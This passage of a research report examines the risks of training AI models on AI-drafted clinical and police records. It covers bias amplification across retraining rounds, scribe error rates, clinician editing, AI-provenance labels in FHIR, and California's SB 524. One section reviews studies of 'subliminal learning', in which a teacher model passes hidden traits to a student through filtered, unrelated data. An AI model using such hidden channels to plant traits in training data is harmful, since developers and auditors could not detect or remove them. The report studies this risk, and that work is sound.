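| Human text only | 13.2 | 13.2 | 13.2 | 13.2 |
| 1 | 15.8 | 16.4 | 17.5 | 16.4 |
| 2 | 15.4 | 18.8 | 17.4 | 16.4 |
| 3 | 15.9 | 15.6 | 14.2 | 18.2 |
| 4 | 20.4 | 13.9 | 18.3 | 19.7 |
| 5 | 19.4 | 13.5 | 17.9 | 18.9 |

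The gap widened in the first round of all four versions. In one version it later returned almost to its starting point, but that model's accuracy at recognising professions also fell, from 80% to 72%. The gap may have narrowed because the model got worse for everyone. The scores jump by several points between rounds, so small differences between the columns mean little.

Proskurina and colleagues argue that bias can grow unnoticed because standard quality measures look fine. In the first column of the table, perplexity improved from 16.1 to 10.6 over the five rounds. But the researchers measured perplexity on each round's own training text, which became easier for the model to predict. The model's score on MMLU, a broad exam for language models, fell from 42% to 32%, so at least one standard test did show the damage.

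The first round supports their argument better, because the gap score rose by 2.7 points while the exam score hardly moved. However, the earlier training on human biographies had raised the gap score by 2.9 points, from 10.3 to 13.2, so one round of AI-written text raised it about as much as ordinary human text had.

### When traits fade instead

Bias does not necessarily grow as it passes from one model to the next. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, gave language models one of seven traits, including sycophancy and superstitious optimism, then trained each new model on its predecessor's output. Most traits faded or stayed about the same. Of 270 runs with free-form documents, only 12 strengthened the trait by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale.

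The rare increases were sensitive to small changes in the starting data. In one case, a model learned a superstitious outlook from 24 examples and became more superstitious in later rounds. With 26 examples, the trait nearly disappeared. Large increases also tended to make the writing incoherent, which a hospital would probably notice.

A trait grew reliably only when the researchers kept updating the same model and trained it to prefer its own recent answers to the original model's. Restarting from the original model each time mostly prevented the increase. A vendor would come closest to the riskier setup if it repeatedly updated one scribe to favour the kind of draft clinicians accept, especially if clinicians accept most drafts unchanged.

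Proskurina and colleagues also consider restarting safer, but only their results for continued biographies support this. With whole biographies, the restarted model ended with the wider gap in errors between men and women. Roe and colleagues instead had a language model rate how strongly a trait showed in the text. The error gap is more relevant to hospital records, and it can grow without any obvious change in the writing.

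### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Comparing labels with the original evidence can reveal an omitted trigger or a skewed code. *Subliminal learning* is harder to detect, because a model passes on a trait through data that seem unrelated to it. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) summarises the original 2025 experiments by Alex Cloud and colleagues. A "teacher" model instructed to love owls wrote sequences of numbers. After a "student" model was trained on those numbers, the rate at which it chose owls as its favourite animal rose by 48 percentage points, although the researchers had filtered out references to the trait.

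The effect seems to depend on the teacher and student starting with similar internal weights. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, showed this in a small network with two sets of outputs. The teacher used one set to learn to recognise handwritten digits. The student learned only to match the teacher's other outputs on random noise, but it still recognised 75% of digits. A student that started with different weights recognised 9.5%, about the rate expected from guessing. Both sets of outputs depend on the same inner layers, so matching the teacher on noise also moved the student's inner layers towards the teacher's.

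In language models, the frequency of particular numbers can carry much of the signal. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) describes an experiment that replaced a teacher's number sequences with random numbers, drawn according to how often the teacher began a sequence with each one. The random sequences kept 40% to 92% of the effect in small models. A scribe's preferences among harmless words might conceivably carry a signal in the same way.

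An AI scribe rewords what people have said, so the paraphrasing experiment by Gisler and colleagues is the closest comparison. They told GPT-4.1 nano to love a particular animal and had it reword 1,000 sentences on unrelated subjects. Another model checked that each paraphrase kept the original meaning, and the researchers removed any paraphrase that mentioned the animal or used related words. They then trained a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the paraphrases.

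The new model chose dolphins 19 percentage points more often than a copy trained on paraphrases from a teacher with no favourite animal. The difference was 11 points for eagles and 2 to 3 points for elephants and wolves, and the result for owls could have been chance. Training on paraphrases of sentences that insulted dolphins still produced an 18-point increase, so the sentences' content hardly mattered.

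Medical text seems to transmit a model's preferences less strongly than numbers do. Li and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B a preference for cats and trained student models on its output. The students named cats 91% of the time after training on number sequences and 34% after training on answers to medical questions, compared with 3% for a model without the preference.

The trait can also survive several generations. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) passed a preference for owls through ten generations of the same model, training each student only on numbers generated by the model before it. The first teacher mentioned owls in every answer, the first student in 55.6% and the tenth in 21.1%. The researchers chose two of the three chains because their teachers produced plenty of usable numbers, so a typical chain might lose the trait sooner.

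The effect should be weaker in ordinary records than in these experiments. The paraphrasing study used the same model as teacher and student. A vendor that retrains its own scribe might do the same, but a hospital that builds a successor on another company's model usually would not. However, *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports transfer between different models when researchers selected the training examples that best carried a trait.

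The training method matters too. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found the effect only when they trained a small add-on to the model, using a common method called LoRA that takes little compute, and not when they updated the whole model. The effect also depended on using the same background instructions in training and testing. In one test, a student model mentioned wolves in 50% of answers with matching instructions and 13% with none, compared with 9% before training. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports meaningful transfer in only one of four models when the teacher model got its preference from an instruction.

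Real records also contain human edits and text from many sources, and Vo and colleagues list mixed data as an open question. More familiar biases, such as a scribe's habit of omitting travel, can pass to the next model without a hidden channel. Subliminal learning is more relevant as a reason to doubt that developers can make AI-written records safe by deleting the ones with visible errors.

### Measuring the bias in a real hospital

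None of these experiments used notes that clinicians had signed in routine care. A hospital needs to know the *pass-through*, which is the bias that a successor model gains from AI-written records divided by the bias in the labels. A value of 1 means the successor copies the bias, and a higher value means it amplifies the bias.

To measure how much bias passes through, the hospital could label the same past patients twice, once from the signed notes and once by having clinicians work from the original evidence, as in the audit of test labels. The team would train identical models on each set of labels, repeating the training several times to average out random variation, and then run them on new patients whom clinicians had also labelled from the original evidence.

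Suppose the clinicians find a trigger for 40% of the clots, while the signed notes include one for only 30%. The model trained on the clinicians' labels classifies 40% of new clots as provoked, and the model trained on the notes classifies 26% as provoked. The 10-point bias in the notes became a 14-point bias in the model, so the pass-through is 1.4. Training added 4 points, which is an estimate of δ. If that model later supplied 80% of new labels, Taori and Hashimoto's formula would cap further amplification at about 20 points.

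With 2,000 new patients, the margin of error on a share near 30% is about 2 percentage points. That is small enough to distinguish a pass-through of 1.4 from simple copying, but detecting smaller effects would require more patients. The team should also report the result separately for groups such as recent travellers, because amplification in one group and dampening in another could cancel out in the average.

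Like the audit, the study would need to include visits in which nobody used a scribe, for comparison. Choosing at random which visits use one would keep the result from being distorted by differences between doctors who like the tool and those who avoid it. The team could then let the successor draft labels for another group of patients, train one new model on the raw drafts and another on drafts that clinicians had corrected, and measure how much of the bias the corrections removed.

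## What AI drafts get wrong and what people correct before signing

A signed note contains any errors the signer left in the draft or added to it. A data team can treat AI-drafted notes much like notes that people wrote if signers remove nearly all the draft's errors, but if signers remove few, the signature is no reason to trust a label taken from the note.

### How many errors drafts contain

In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) ran 25 mock primary care consultations through 18 versions of their own drafting software, which produced 450 notes. Two doctors checked each note against the transcript, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements. Of the 12,999 sentences in the notes, 191 (1.47%) had no support in the conversation. Of the 49,590 sentences in the transcripts, 1,712 (3.45%) contained relevant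 information that the note left out.

Those two percentages have different denominators, so comparing them makes omissions look rarer than they were. The average note had about 0.4 unsupported sentences and 3.8 omissions. Errors that could change a patient's diagnosis or treatment were less common, at roughly one unsupported sentence in every five notes and two omissions in every three notes.

The error rate also depended heavily on the software's instructions. One rewrite of those instructions cut serious omissions in 25 notes from 24 to 10. But adding a step that first broke the transcript into separate facts raised serious hallucinations from 4 to 25. A vendor's update could therefore change the pattern of errors in a hospital's files without anyone at the hospital noticing.

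Studies of scribes in real clinics depend more on doctors' memories. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026), 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis, used a scribe for 7,545 notes in the summer of 2024 and graded 356 of the drafts. They found that 18% of the drafts had omissions, 11.5% had invented content, and 9.3% garbled details from the conversation or attributed them to the wrong person. In 5.3% of the drafts, an error could have caused serious harm if left uncorrected. The physicians graded drafts from their own visits, typically about four hours later, so they couldn't report an omission if they had forgotten the missing detail too.

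Stanford University (2026) reports a different mix for 100 AI-written hospital summaries, with omissions in 25%, inaccuracies in 20% and hallucinations in only 2%.

Much of this variation may come from how errors are counted. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, audited 565 notes from three commercial scribes. Their first search proposed 13,678 possible errors, of which 5,898 seemed important. Two AI models then tried to refute each of these, and 618 remained. Without this step, the researchers would have reported about ten errors per note instead of one. Omissions made up 23.1% of their final list, compared with 54% to 86% in other published audits. But they found an omission in 15.4% of notes, close to the 18% at Davis. A buyer can learn very little from a scribe's "2% error rate" without knowing how the errors were counted.

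Asgari and colleagues cite an estimate that human-written notes also have at least one error and four omissions per note, which is no better than their software's drafts. Direct comparisons favour people, however. In *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries*, reviewers of 100 hospital stays found an average of 2.91 errors in the AI summaries and 1.82 in the physicians', but no significant difference in overall quality. UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (April 2026) describes an evaluation that compared 11 AI scribes with human note-takers, using actors as patients. According to The Hospitalist, the AI notes scored worse on all ten measures of quality, especially thoroughness.

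Both comparisons are between raw drafts and finished human notes, so they show how much work is left for the reviewer but not how good the signed note will be.

### Which way the errors lean

An omission can usually change a label in only one direction. If a note leaves out a patient's flight, for example, a provoked blood clot can be labeled unprovoked. If omissions are the main problem, labels from AI drafts will tend to undercount symptoms, triggers and risk factors.

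Other errors add findings. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*, a 2026 review of scribe technology, describes drafts that turn a doctor's question into something the patient reported, or a relative's illness into the patient's own. A symptom the patient denied can appear as present. The review also lists overstated certainty and the "overconfident completion of familiar clinical patterns", in which the draft fills in what patients with a given complaint usually have. This last error would make unusual patients look typical, so rare cases would be lost from the records even without repeated training on AI-written text.

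Whether the additions and omissions cancel out depends on the label. They may not for "provoked clot", because a language model is unlikely to invent a flight. A doctor's routine question about chest pain, however, could easily lead to a false positive for "chest pain".

There is some evidence that different systems err on the same cases. In one consultation, a clinician proposed a treatment and then explicitly withdrew it, but two of the three products that Fox and colleagues tested recorded the treatment as given. People and AI can also leave out the same things. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, an audit of 50 AI drafts found six omissions. Six physicians had also written notes by hand for those six cases, and 21 of their 36 notes left out the same item as the AI draft. Not every omission in a signed note should therefore be blamed on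 the scribe, though the researchers suggest that these missing details may not have mattered much.

The clearest evidence of systematic bias comes from social care. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, took the records of 617 older people from a London council, swapped the person's gender in a copy of each, and had language models summarise both versions. Meta's Llama 3 showed no difference between the two. Google's Gemma put more emphasis on physical and mental health problems when the record described a man, and more often played down a woman's needs. Since the versions differed only in gender, the difference must have come from the model. A council that used Gemma's summaries to label people as having high or low needs would have undercounted women's needs. Both models date from 2024, so the result is more useful for understanding how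 such a bias can arise than for judging which current products have it.

The billing incentive that Togunwa and Platt describe could also push errors toward overstating the work done. But a rise in billing after a hospital adopts a scribe wouldn't prove that the notes exaggerate, because doctors who write from memory often leave out work they did. Someone would have to compare the billing codes with recordings of the visits to distinguish overcoding from better record-keeping.

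### What clinicians change

The University of California, Irvine, kept AI drafts and finished notes from an outpatient pilot that began in late 2023, and its researchers have published several studies of them. The first, *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026), compared 62,811 draft sections, such as the history of an illness or the treatment plan, with the final versions. Clinicians did much more than proofread. They dropped 216,199 sentences, replaced 52,542 and inserted 165,939, or about 3.4 dropped and 2.6 inserted per section.

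The method of matching sentences affects these totals. If a doctor heavily reworded a sentence, the software counted it as one dropped sentence and one inserted sentence. It also counted nearly identical sentences as unchanged, so a long sentence that lost only the word "no" might not count as an edit.

Many edits to AI drafts concern the facts that labels depend on. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, read the changes in 200 edited notes from 33 specialties and sorted them into 713 groups, which could each count under more than one heading. Tests, procedures or orders were involved in 40.0%, symptoms in 30.3%, medication in 27.3% and diagnoses in 25.9%. Only 7.2% involved tone or certainty. One clinician changed "Keppra one pump" to "Keppra 500 mg", and another changed "epilepsy" to "refractory focal epilepsy". The researchers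 chose only notes that had been edited, so these figures don't show how often clinicians correct AI drafts.

#### Hedging

To test whether clinicians make drafts more cautious, Zhou and colleagues searched for 536 words and phrases that express certainty or doubt. The passages that clinicians replaced had 6,990 of these terms, and the replacements had 10,381. Clinicians added hedging to 4,803 sections that had none in the replaced text, and removed it completely from 3,135. The most common substitution was changing "likely" to "possibly".

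The researchers conclude that editing shifts notes towards uncertainty, which may be right, but most of the increase in hedging terms seems to reflect clinicians writing more. The replacement passages averaged 5.45 words per section, up from 3.8, while hedging terms rose only from about 29 to 30 per 1,000 words. The word list also has 386 terms for doubt and 46 for certainty, and the terms it tracks include "or" and "if", so almost any added text will contain some apparent doubt.

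If an AI draft says "pneumonia" and the physician changes it to "possible pneumonia", a data team that labels records by searching for the word "pneumonia" will give both versions the same label, so the correction won't affect the training labels.

#### Stigmatizing language

Editing can also introduce bias. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Documentation*, checked 66,297 pairs of draft and final sections from the same pilot for 251 terms that can stigmatize patients. At least one term appeared in 21.4% of the drafts and 24.0% of the final versions. Clinicians removed 4,014 terms and added 7,253, including "refused", "unreliable" and "poor historian", a phrase for a patient who gives a confusing account.

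The percentages overstate how much of this language is insulting. "Control" accounts for about a third of the matches in the drafts, and "failure" is also near the top. Many of these matches probably come from ordinary phrases such as "blood pressure control" and "heart failure". Clinicians most often added the word "states", as in "patient states", which some readers take as a sign of doubt and others as a convention. "Apparently", the second most common addition, is a better example of scepticism.

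The final note is sometimes more biased than the draft. Even with a stricter word list, a successor model trained on the final notes would learn some of the clinicians' attitudes along with their corrections.

#### Lay wording

Scribes work from conversation, so their drafts often use patients' words. In *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation*, Cho, Guo and colleagues (2026) looked for cases in which a clinician removed an everyday term and added its medical equivalent, such as "hypertension" for "high blood pressure". They found 7,576 cases in 71,173 note sections, which accounted for about 1.2% of the everyday terms that clinicians deleted. Many of these changes were trivial, such as "treatment" for "therapy".

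Everyday and medical terms changed much more, both becoming nearly 30% less frequent, which suggests that clinicians cut the drafts heavily. Yet in the study of stigmatizing language, the average section grew slightly, from 205 to 210 words. Both studies use data from the same hospital and overlapping periods. Their results may differ because the study of stigmatizing language excluded 32,034 sections with no final text, about a third of the original set, whereas Cho and colleagues mention no such exclusion.

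Those sections may have been empty because doctors rejected a third of the drafts outright. That would be the most important correction in the pilot, and the counts of edited sentences leave it out. But doctors may also never have intended to use those sections, in which case leaving them empty wasn't a correction.

### What an unedited sentence means

None of the Irvine studies compared the notes with what happened in the room, so they can show that a clinician changed a dose, but not whether the new dose was right or how many wrong doses were left unchanged. The clinician may have checked an unedited sentence and found it correct, skimmed it, or never read it.

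In the Davis figures, physicians left 14.9% of 960 AI drafts completely unedited. They had found no fault with 68% of the drafts they graded, so every unedited draft could have been fine. But the unedited drafts could also have contained errors that physicians missed or ignored, and a count of changed words can't distinguish these possibilities.

Clinicians differ widely in how much they edit. At Davis, the typical draft had 9% of its words changed, but individual physicians' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. Among 207 clinicians at Irvine, Cho and colleagues identified 28 who rewrote drafts extensively and four who made essentially no changes to the terms the study tracked. If one of those four worked in a specialty with few other doctors, most of that specialty's signed notes might be unedited AI output, and a hospital-wide average would not show it.

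### Errors that reviewers miss

Researchers need to know where the errors are before they can measure how well reviewers catch them. In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025) planted errors in four AI-drafted replies to patients and asked 20 primary care physicians to review them in a simulation. Each error was missed by at least 13 of the 20, and only one physician caught all four. More than a third sent the faulty drafts unedited.

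The result casts doubt on the idea that a doctor's signature makes a draft as reliable as the doctor's own writing, although replies to patients differ from medical notes, and a doctor who has just examined someone should notice more than one working from an unfamiliar chart.

One AI draft in the emergency department study became an unplanned test because it described a splint and a dressing that the patient had never received. Six physicians each used that draft to write a note, and five removed the false procedures. The one who kept them was the least experienced. Five of six is a much better catch rate, but it comes from one conspicuous error.

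Time pressure probably affects what people correct. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025), ten trainee doctors at New York University had ten minutes to read a patient's chart and three minutes to improve a summary of the hospital stay. For each of 100 patients, they edited one summary by AI and one by the patient's own physicians, without knowing which was which. They changed 31.5% of the AI text and 44.8% of the physicians' text.

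Senior doctors then compared the edited versions. They judged the physician-drafted version freer of false statements in 52 of 200 comparisons and the AI-drafted version freer in 19. The other 129 were ties, and most of the differences were slight. The AI-drafted versions were more complete. Small and colleagues call the result on false statements the first evidence that AI drafts may lead hurried clinicians to make more documentation errors. However, the senior doctors didn't rate the summaries before editing, so the trainees may simply have had more false statements to find in the AI drafts. The tool used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and current models may make fewer errors.

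Obvious mistakes are easier to correct. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes a Dutch cardiology clinic whose AI scribe turned the drug nebivolol into a Dutch phrase meaning "patient reports no fun", an error few doctors would sign. Omissions are harder to notice because they leave nothing odd on the page. *For the record*, a 2026 review, points out that AI drafts usually read fluently even when they contain omissions or hallucinations serious enough to change a patient's care.

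Review could introduce bias if reviewers catch false statements more often than omissions. Suppose 400 of 1,000 patients have provoked clots, meaning clots with an identifiable trigger. The drafts omit the trigger for 50 of them and give a false trigger to 50 patients whose clots were unprovoked, so the total is still 400. If reviewers remove 80% of the false triggers, which are visible in the text, but restore only 30% of the missing ones, the total in the signed records falls to 375.

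| | Raw drafts | Signed notes |
|---|---|---|
| Triggers missing | 50 | 35 |
| False triggers | 50 | 10 |
| Wrong labels | 100 | 45 |
| Clots labelled "provoked" | 400 | 375 |

Review has cut the number of wrong labels by more than half, so each patient's note is more likely to be right. But omissions and additions no longer balance as they did in the raw drafts, so a successor model trained on the signed notes would learn a less accurate estimate of how common provoked clots are. The catch rates in this example are invented, and nobody seems to have measured them separately for omissions and additions in routine notes.

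Outside medicine, there is little evidence about how people review AI drafts. CARE mentions reports of false suicide warnings in British social-care records, which suggest that social workers miss some errors when they check drafts, but the reports don't include a rate. Axon plans to compare Draft One's drafts with officers' finished reports, which would give the company the data for a police version of the Irvine studies. California's law on keeping drafts could eventually let outsiders make the same comparison. Both would still need the body-camera footage to tell corrected errors from changes in style.

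### What a signature can mean

Hospitals use signatures mainly to establish who is responsible for a note. *Unseen Risks of Clinical Speech-to-Text Systems* (2026) points out that clinicians are legally responsible for the accuracy of their notes even though vendors control how the software works. This gives clinicians a reason to check their notes, but they are just as responsible for notes they never read, so a data team can't infer a note's accuracy from responsibility alone.

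A human-attested entry can have at least four histories:

| What the signer did | What a data team can infer |
|---|---|
| Wrote the entry without seeing a draft | The statements are the signer's own, along with any mistakes. Text copied from earlier notes is an exception. |
| Edited a draft | The signer chose the changed words. The rest may or may not have had their attention. |
| Reviewed a draft and changed nothing | The signer noticed nothing that seemed worth correcting. Omissions are the likeliest errors to remain. |
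| Only signed | The signer accepted responsibility. The labels are as accurate as the raw draft. |

The last two histories leave identical text, and how long the note was open on screen is only a rough guide to which one occurred, because a doctor may read a short note properly in 20 seconds or leave a long one open while answering the phone.

Even when a note is known to have been edited, the edits may cover only part of it. The emergency physician might correct the anticoagulant dose and rewrite the follow-up plan without thinking about the flight. The hospital's log would correctly describe the note as edited, but "unprovoked" would still be the scribe's mistake. A training label needs a more specific check, which is whether a person considered the particular fact behind it.

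### Errors that the next AI system reads

An error left in a signed note can affect later notes before anyone trains a model on it, because AI tools also read the record. Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci tested this in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (November 2026), using MIMIC-III, a database of hospital records from before language models could write notes. For each of 300 hospital stays, they had AI models read all the notes and write the "hospital course", the part of a discharge summary that describes what happened.

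#### Adding AI summaries

In the first experiment, the model Qwen3.8-27B summarized the earlier notes, and the researchers inserted the summaries into the record. For comparison, they made other versions by inserting the same amount of text, either copied from human notes or taken from standard templates. The inserted text made up 5% to 50% of each record.

The AI summaries made the later output slightly worse. When they accounted for a quarter of the record, all seven models that read it wrote text that matched the physicians' own summaries less closely than when the record contained copied human text instead. Scores fell by 0.66 to 1.13 points on a 100-point measure of matching word sequences. When AI summaries accounted for half the record, an AI judge rated the main model's accuracy 0.47 points lower on a five-point scale than when random snippets of human notes were used instead. The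 effect was consistent, but Liu and colleagues call it modest, at about half the variation between repeated runs of the same model.

The later summaries were also longer and included more claims that the physicians' versions lacked, but the share of claims that contradicted the physicians barely changed. Some of the extra claims may have been true but unimportant, so the problem is more clutter than falsehood.

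To test whether the AI's writing style caused the harm, the researchers had Qwen reword the copied human notes while keeping their content. The reworded notes did no more harm than the originals, with differences of 0.07 points or less. The AI summaries scored 0.28 to 0.92 points below the reworded notes, and the gap grew with the amount of inserted text. The harm therefore came from what the AI summaries included rather than their style.

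#### Planting a diagnosis

The second experiment concerned a subtler error that Liu and colleagues call an *overcall*, an unconfirmed diagnosis that the clinician would have left out. For example, a physician may write "local recurrence unlikely" about a patient's cancer only because the patient keeps asking, and an AI system may then record recurrence as a possibility under consideration.

To imitate this kind of error, the researchers picked a diagnosis that appeared nowhere in the patient's record. Qwen first made a control version by rewording a passage from one note without changing its meaning. It then added the diagnosis to the same passage as possible or not yet excluded. Both versions had AI wording, so any difference in the later summaries had to come from the added diagnosis.

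The main model, Gemma-4-26B, repeated the diagnosis in 24.6% of cases when it often accompanies the patient's main illness and in 16.1% when it rarely does. The difference was not statistically significant. Among five other models, the rates ranged from 5.8% to 31.2% for related diagnoses and from 2.5% to 23.9% for unrelated ones. When the models repeated the diagnosis, they almost always kept it as a possibility. They stated it as fact in no more than 0.6% of cases. General quality scores hardly changed, so a hospital that monitored only those would have missed the problem.

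The two models with the best accuracy ratings repeated planted diagnoses most often, and the one with the worst rating repeated them least. Each model had instructions to write only from the notes and to preserve any hedging, so a model that repeated "possible pneumonia" was following them. Better models may not solve the problem, because accurately reproducing what a false record says includes repeating its errors.

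A clinician on the research team checked 24 pairs of summaries without knowing which came from the altered record, and agreed with the AI evaluator on 22 of them about whether the planted diagnosis had spread. The clinician considered only 14 of the 24 planted diagnoses to be real overcalls, and most of the other ten to be reasonable given the record. The 24.6% and 16.1% are therefore better treated as rates for planted mentions than for proven mistakes. Seven of the 14 overcalls had spread, and five of those seven seemed likely to lead to unnecessary tests or a change in care. Seven out of 14 is not an estimate of how often overcalls spread, because the researchers chose a sample in which half the diagnoses had spread. The planted text used the stiff wording of official diagnosis codes, which real notes seldom use.

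This experiment tested only how models read the altered records. No model was trained on them, so deleting the false sentence would have ended its effect on later summaries. The false possibility would reach a training set through another signed note. If a physician signs a summary that repeats it, the record then has two notes that mention it, and a data team could take the second as confirmation of the first.

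### A trial of the signature

A hospital could run a randomised trial to compare the accuracy of signed AI drafts with that of notes clinicians write unaided. The scribe would record every visit and produce a draft. For a random half of the visits, the clinician would write the note without ever seeing the draft. For the other half, the clinician would edit and sign the draft as usual. Other clinicians would then label every visit from the original evidence, as in the audit of test labels.

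Three comparisons would follow:

1. Comparing raw drafts with signed drafts shows how many wrong labels review corrects and how many it adds. The team should count omissions and false additions separately.
2. Comparing signed drafts with unaided notes shows whether a reviewed AI draft is as good a source of labels as a note that a person wrote.
3. Comparing unaided notes with the drafts that their authors never saw shows how often people and the scribe make the same mistake independently.

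With 1,000 visits in each half and wrong labels in about 5% of the notes, the trial could detect a difference of roughly 2 or 3 percentage points. If one in ten raw drafts gave a wrong label, reviewers would have about 100 errors to catch, enough to estimate their overall catch rate to within 10 points. Because clinicians edit so differently, the trial would need dozens of them, and the margins would be somewhat wider than those given here.

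A cheaper, narrower study could plant errors in drafts to test whether clinicians catch additions more often than omissions. Putting false statements into real patients' notes would be unethical, so actors could play the patients. Researchers could then remove a fact from some drafts and add a false statement to others. Clinicians would have to work at their normal pace without knowing which drafts had been altered. If they caught additions much more often than omissions, hospitals would have good reason to accept a signature as support for what a note includes, but to check the recording before treating a missing fact as a "no".

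## Recording who wrote each entry

A data team can treat edited, unedited and unaided notes differently only if it can tell them apart. This is easy when a note is written, because the drafting software has its own draft, the recording it worked from and the clinician's final version. That information then has to be kept through signing, coding and extraction, the steps at which it was lost for the note about the woman with the clot.

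### Labels in health records

*FHIR* (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources) is a format for exchanging health records between computer systems. It divides a record into *resources*, which are like small forms with named fields. One resource may hold a diagnosis and another a laboratory result. *AI Transparency on FHIR* is a guide to marking resources that AI helped to produce. It comes from HL7, the organisation that publishes FHIR, and its contributors include people from NIST and the agency that runs Medicare.

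When AI has produced or changed any part of a FHIR resource, the system responsible must add the code AIAST ("Artificial Intelligence asserted") to a standard field at the top. Every FHIR resource has this field, so the same check works for all of them. HL7's July 2026 draft made the label optional because labels might have adverse effects in some uses, but HL7 has since made it compulsory.

The code doesn't show how much AI contributed or whether a person checked the result. A system may also label individual fields to give more detail. In HL7's example, a diagnostic report, the extra label is attached to the code for the conclusion, a bloodstream infection.

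A *Provenance record* can supply the rest. This is a separate resource that points to an entry, or to one field in it, and can name:

- the AI system, with its version and maker
- a *model card*, which describes how the model was trained and how well it works
- the prompt and the patient data that the system received
- the time of use and the entries that the system produced
- the people involved, such as a clinician who verified the output.

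Provenance records are optional. A program can search for those attached to a given entry, but HL7 warns that finding none doesn't mean AI wasn't involved. The system that produced the entry may have added only the label.

### A diagnosis from draft to dataset

Suppose the scribe in the emergency department fills in a FHIR diagnosis for the woman with the clot, entering the code for pulmonary embolism and the comment "No identifiable trigger". The physician keeps the code, changes the comment to "After a long flight; takes oral contraceptives", and signs. Years later, a research team has to label the clot as provoked or unprovoked, and wants to know whose judgement it is relying on.

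| What reaches the team | What the team can learn | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Label on the whole diagnosis | AI contributed something | Which field, how much, and whether anybody checked it |
| Labels on both fields | AI produced or changed the code and the comment | Whether the physician rewrote either |
| Provenance record | Which model ran, when and on what inputs, and that the physician verified the result | Which words the physician changed |
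| Provenance record and original draft | The physician added the flight and the contraceptives, and kept the code | Whether the physician gave the code any thought |

Only the last row shows that the physician added the trigger. Naming the physician as a verifier in a Provenance record doesn't show who wrote the comment. The hospital could keep the draft or add a second Provenance record that names the physician as the comment's author.

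HL7 doesn't specify whether a field should lose its AI label after a person rewrites it. If the label stays on the comment, a team that discards every AI-labelled field will also discard the physician's correction, the most valuable part of the entry.

Omissions are a harder problem because there is no field to label. In the original version of this case, the scribe left out the flight and the physician didn't notice. The team could discover the omission only by going back to the recording or transcript, so for this kind of error a Provenance record that points to the transcript is far more useful than the label.

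The record of AI authorship may also be lost when a human coder reads an AI-drafted note and enters a billing code. HL7 requires a label if AI influenced the new resource "in any way", but leaves the system that produces the resource to determine whether it did. Coding software would probably report its own AI suggestions, but it might have no information about who drafted the note, in which case the code would be unlabelled.

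### Who uses the guide

HL7's text for formal comment in January 2026 included a note that no official version existed yet. In late November 2026, the working text had the version number 1.0.0 and trial-use status, with a notice that it was "not an authorized publication". Its overview page still had the placeholder "Plain Language Summary goes here".

No hospital or software company appears to have reported using the labels in live records. The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI, 2026) announced in January that the guide uses its model card, which is a sign of support but not of adoption. HL7's registry page *Package Versions* listed no downloads of the guide as of April 2026. This is weak evidence, since the page counts downloads from only one server and developers can get the files elsewhere.

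American regulation now gives vendors less reason to prepare such information. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), from January 2025 certified record software with a predictive tool had to give users 31 facts about the tool, including what data it was trained on and how well it performed. A federal rule finalised on 26 October 2026 drops that requirement. The old rule covered tools, not individual entries, so it would never have produced AIAST labels, but it did make vendors assemble much of what goes into a model card.

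### California's law on police reports

Police forces in California have a legal duty to record AI authorship. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 524 in October 2025, and Police1 gives 1 January 2026 as the date it took effect. The enacted text, in AGORA's *California SB 524*, has four main requirements for a report that AI wrote fully or in part:

1. The report must name every AI program used and state prominently that AI helped to write it.
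2. The officer must sign to confirm that they reviewed the report and that its facts are true.
3. The agency must keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the report.
4. The agency must keep an audit trail that identifies the person who used the AI and any footage that went into the report.

This gives a dataset builder more information than HL7's label does, because comparing the first draft with the final report shows which words changed. The disclosure is also part of the report's text, so it stays with the report when it is copied into another system, whereas a hidden field might be lost. A team could find the AI-assisted reports with a keyword search, as the sheriff's office in Palm Beach County did. If the team then reduces each report to a category such as "threat" or "no threat", it has to record the disclosure in a separate column.

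The law also restricts how vendors may use police data, but it lets them use the data for "accuracy improvement, or system refinement", so the reports can still influence the vendor's later models.

### Could Draft One comply?

While the bill was before the legislature, its supporters disagreed about whether Axon's Draft One already had the required features. Zur's *SB 524* (2025), an analysis for California legislators, quotes the bill's author, Senator Jesse Arreguín, and the state's public defenders. Arreguín said that existing products could already add the disclosure, name the program, keep an audit trail and save the footage, but he did not mention saving the first draft. The public defenders said that agencies could meet every requirement just by adjusting Draft One's settings.

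EFF found in July 2025 that Draft One kept neither the first draft nor a log of edits. An Axon product manager had told police customers that this was "by design", because the company didn't want to create "more disclosure headaches" for them. By Axon's own account, the public defenders were wrong about the first draft.

Audit logs did exist, which may explain part of the disagreement. They recorded that an officer had requested a draft and signed the acknowledgement, but they didn't include any of the text. Agencies couldn't export a list of their AI-assisted reports, and the police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they had no way to make one. When the police in Frederick, Colorado, had the same problem with a journalist's request, Axon exported the list from its own internal records.

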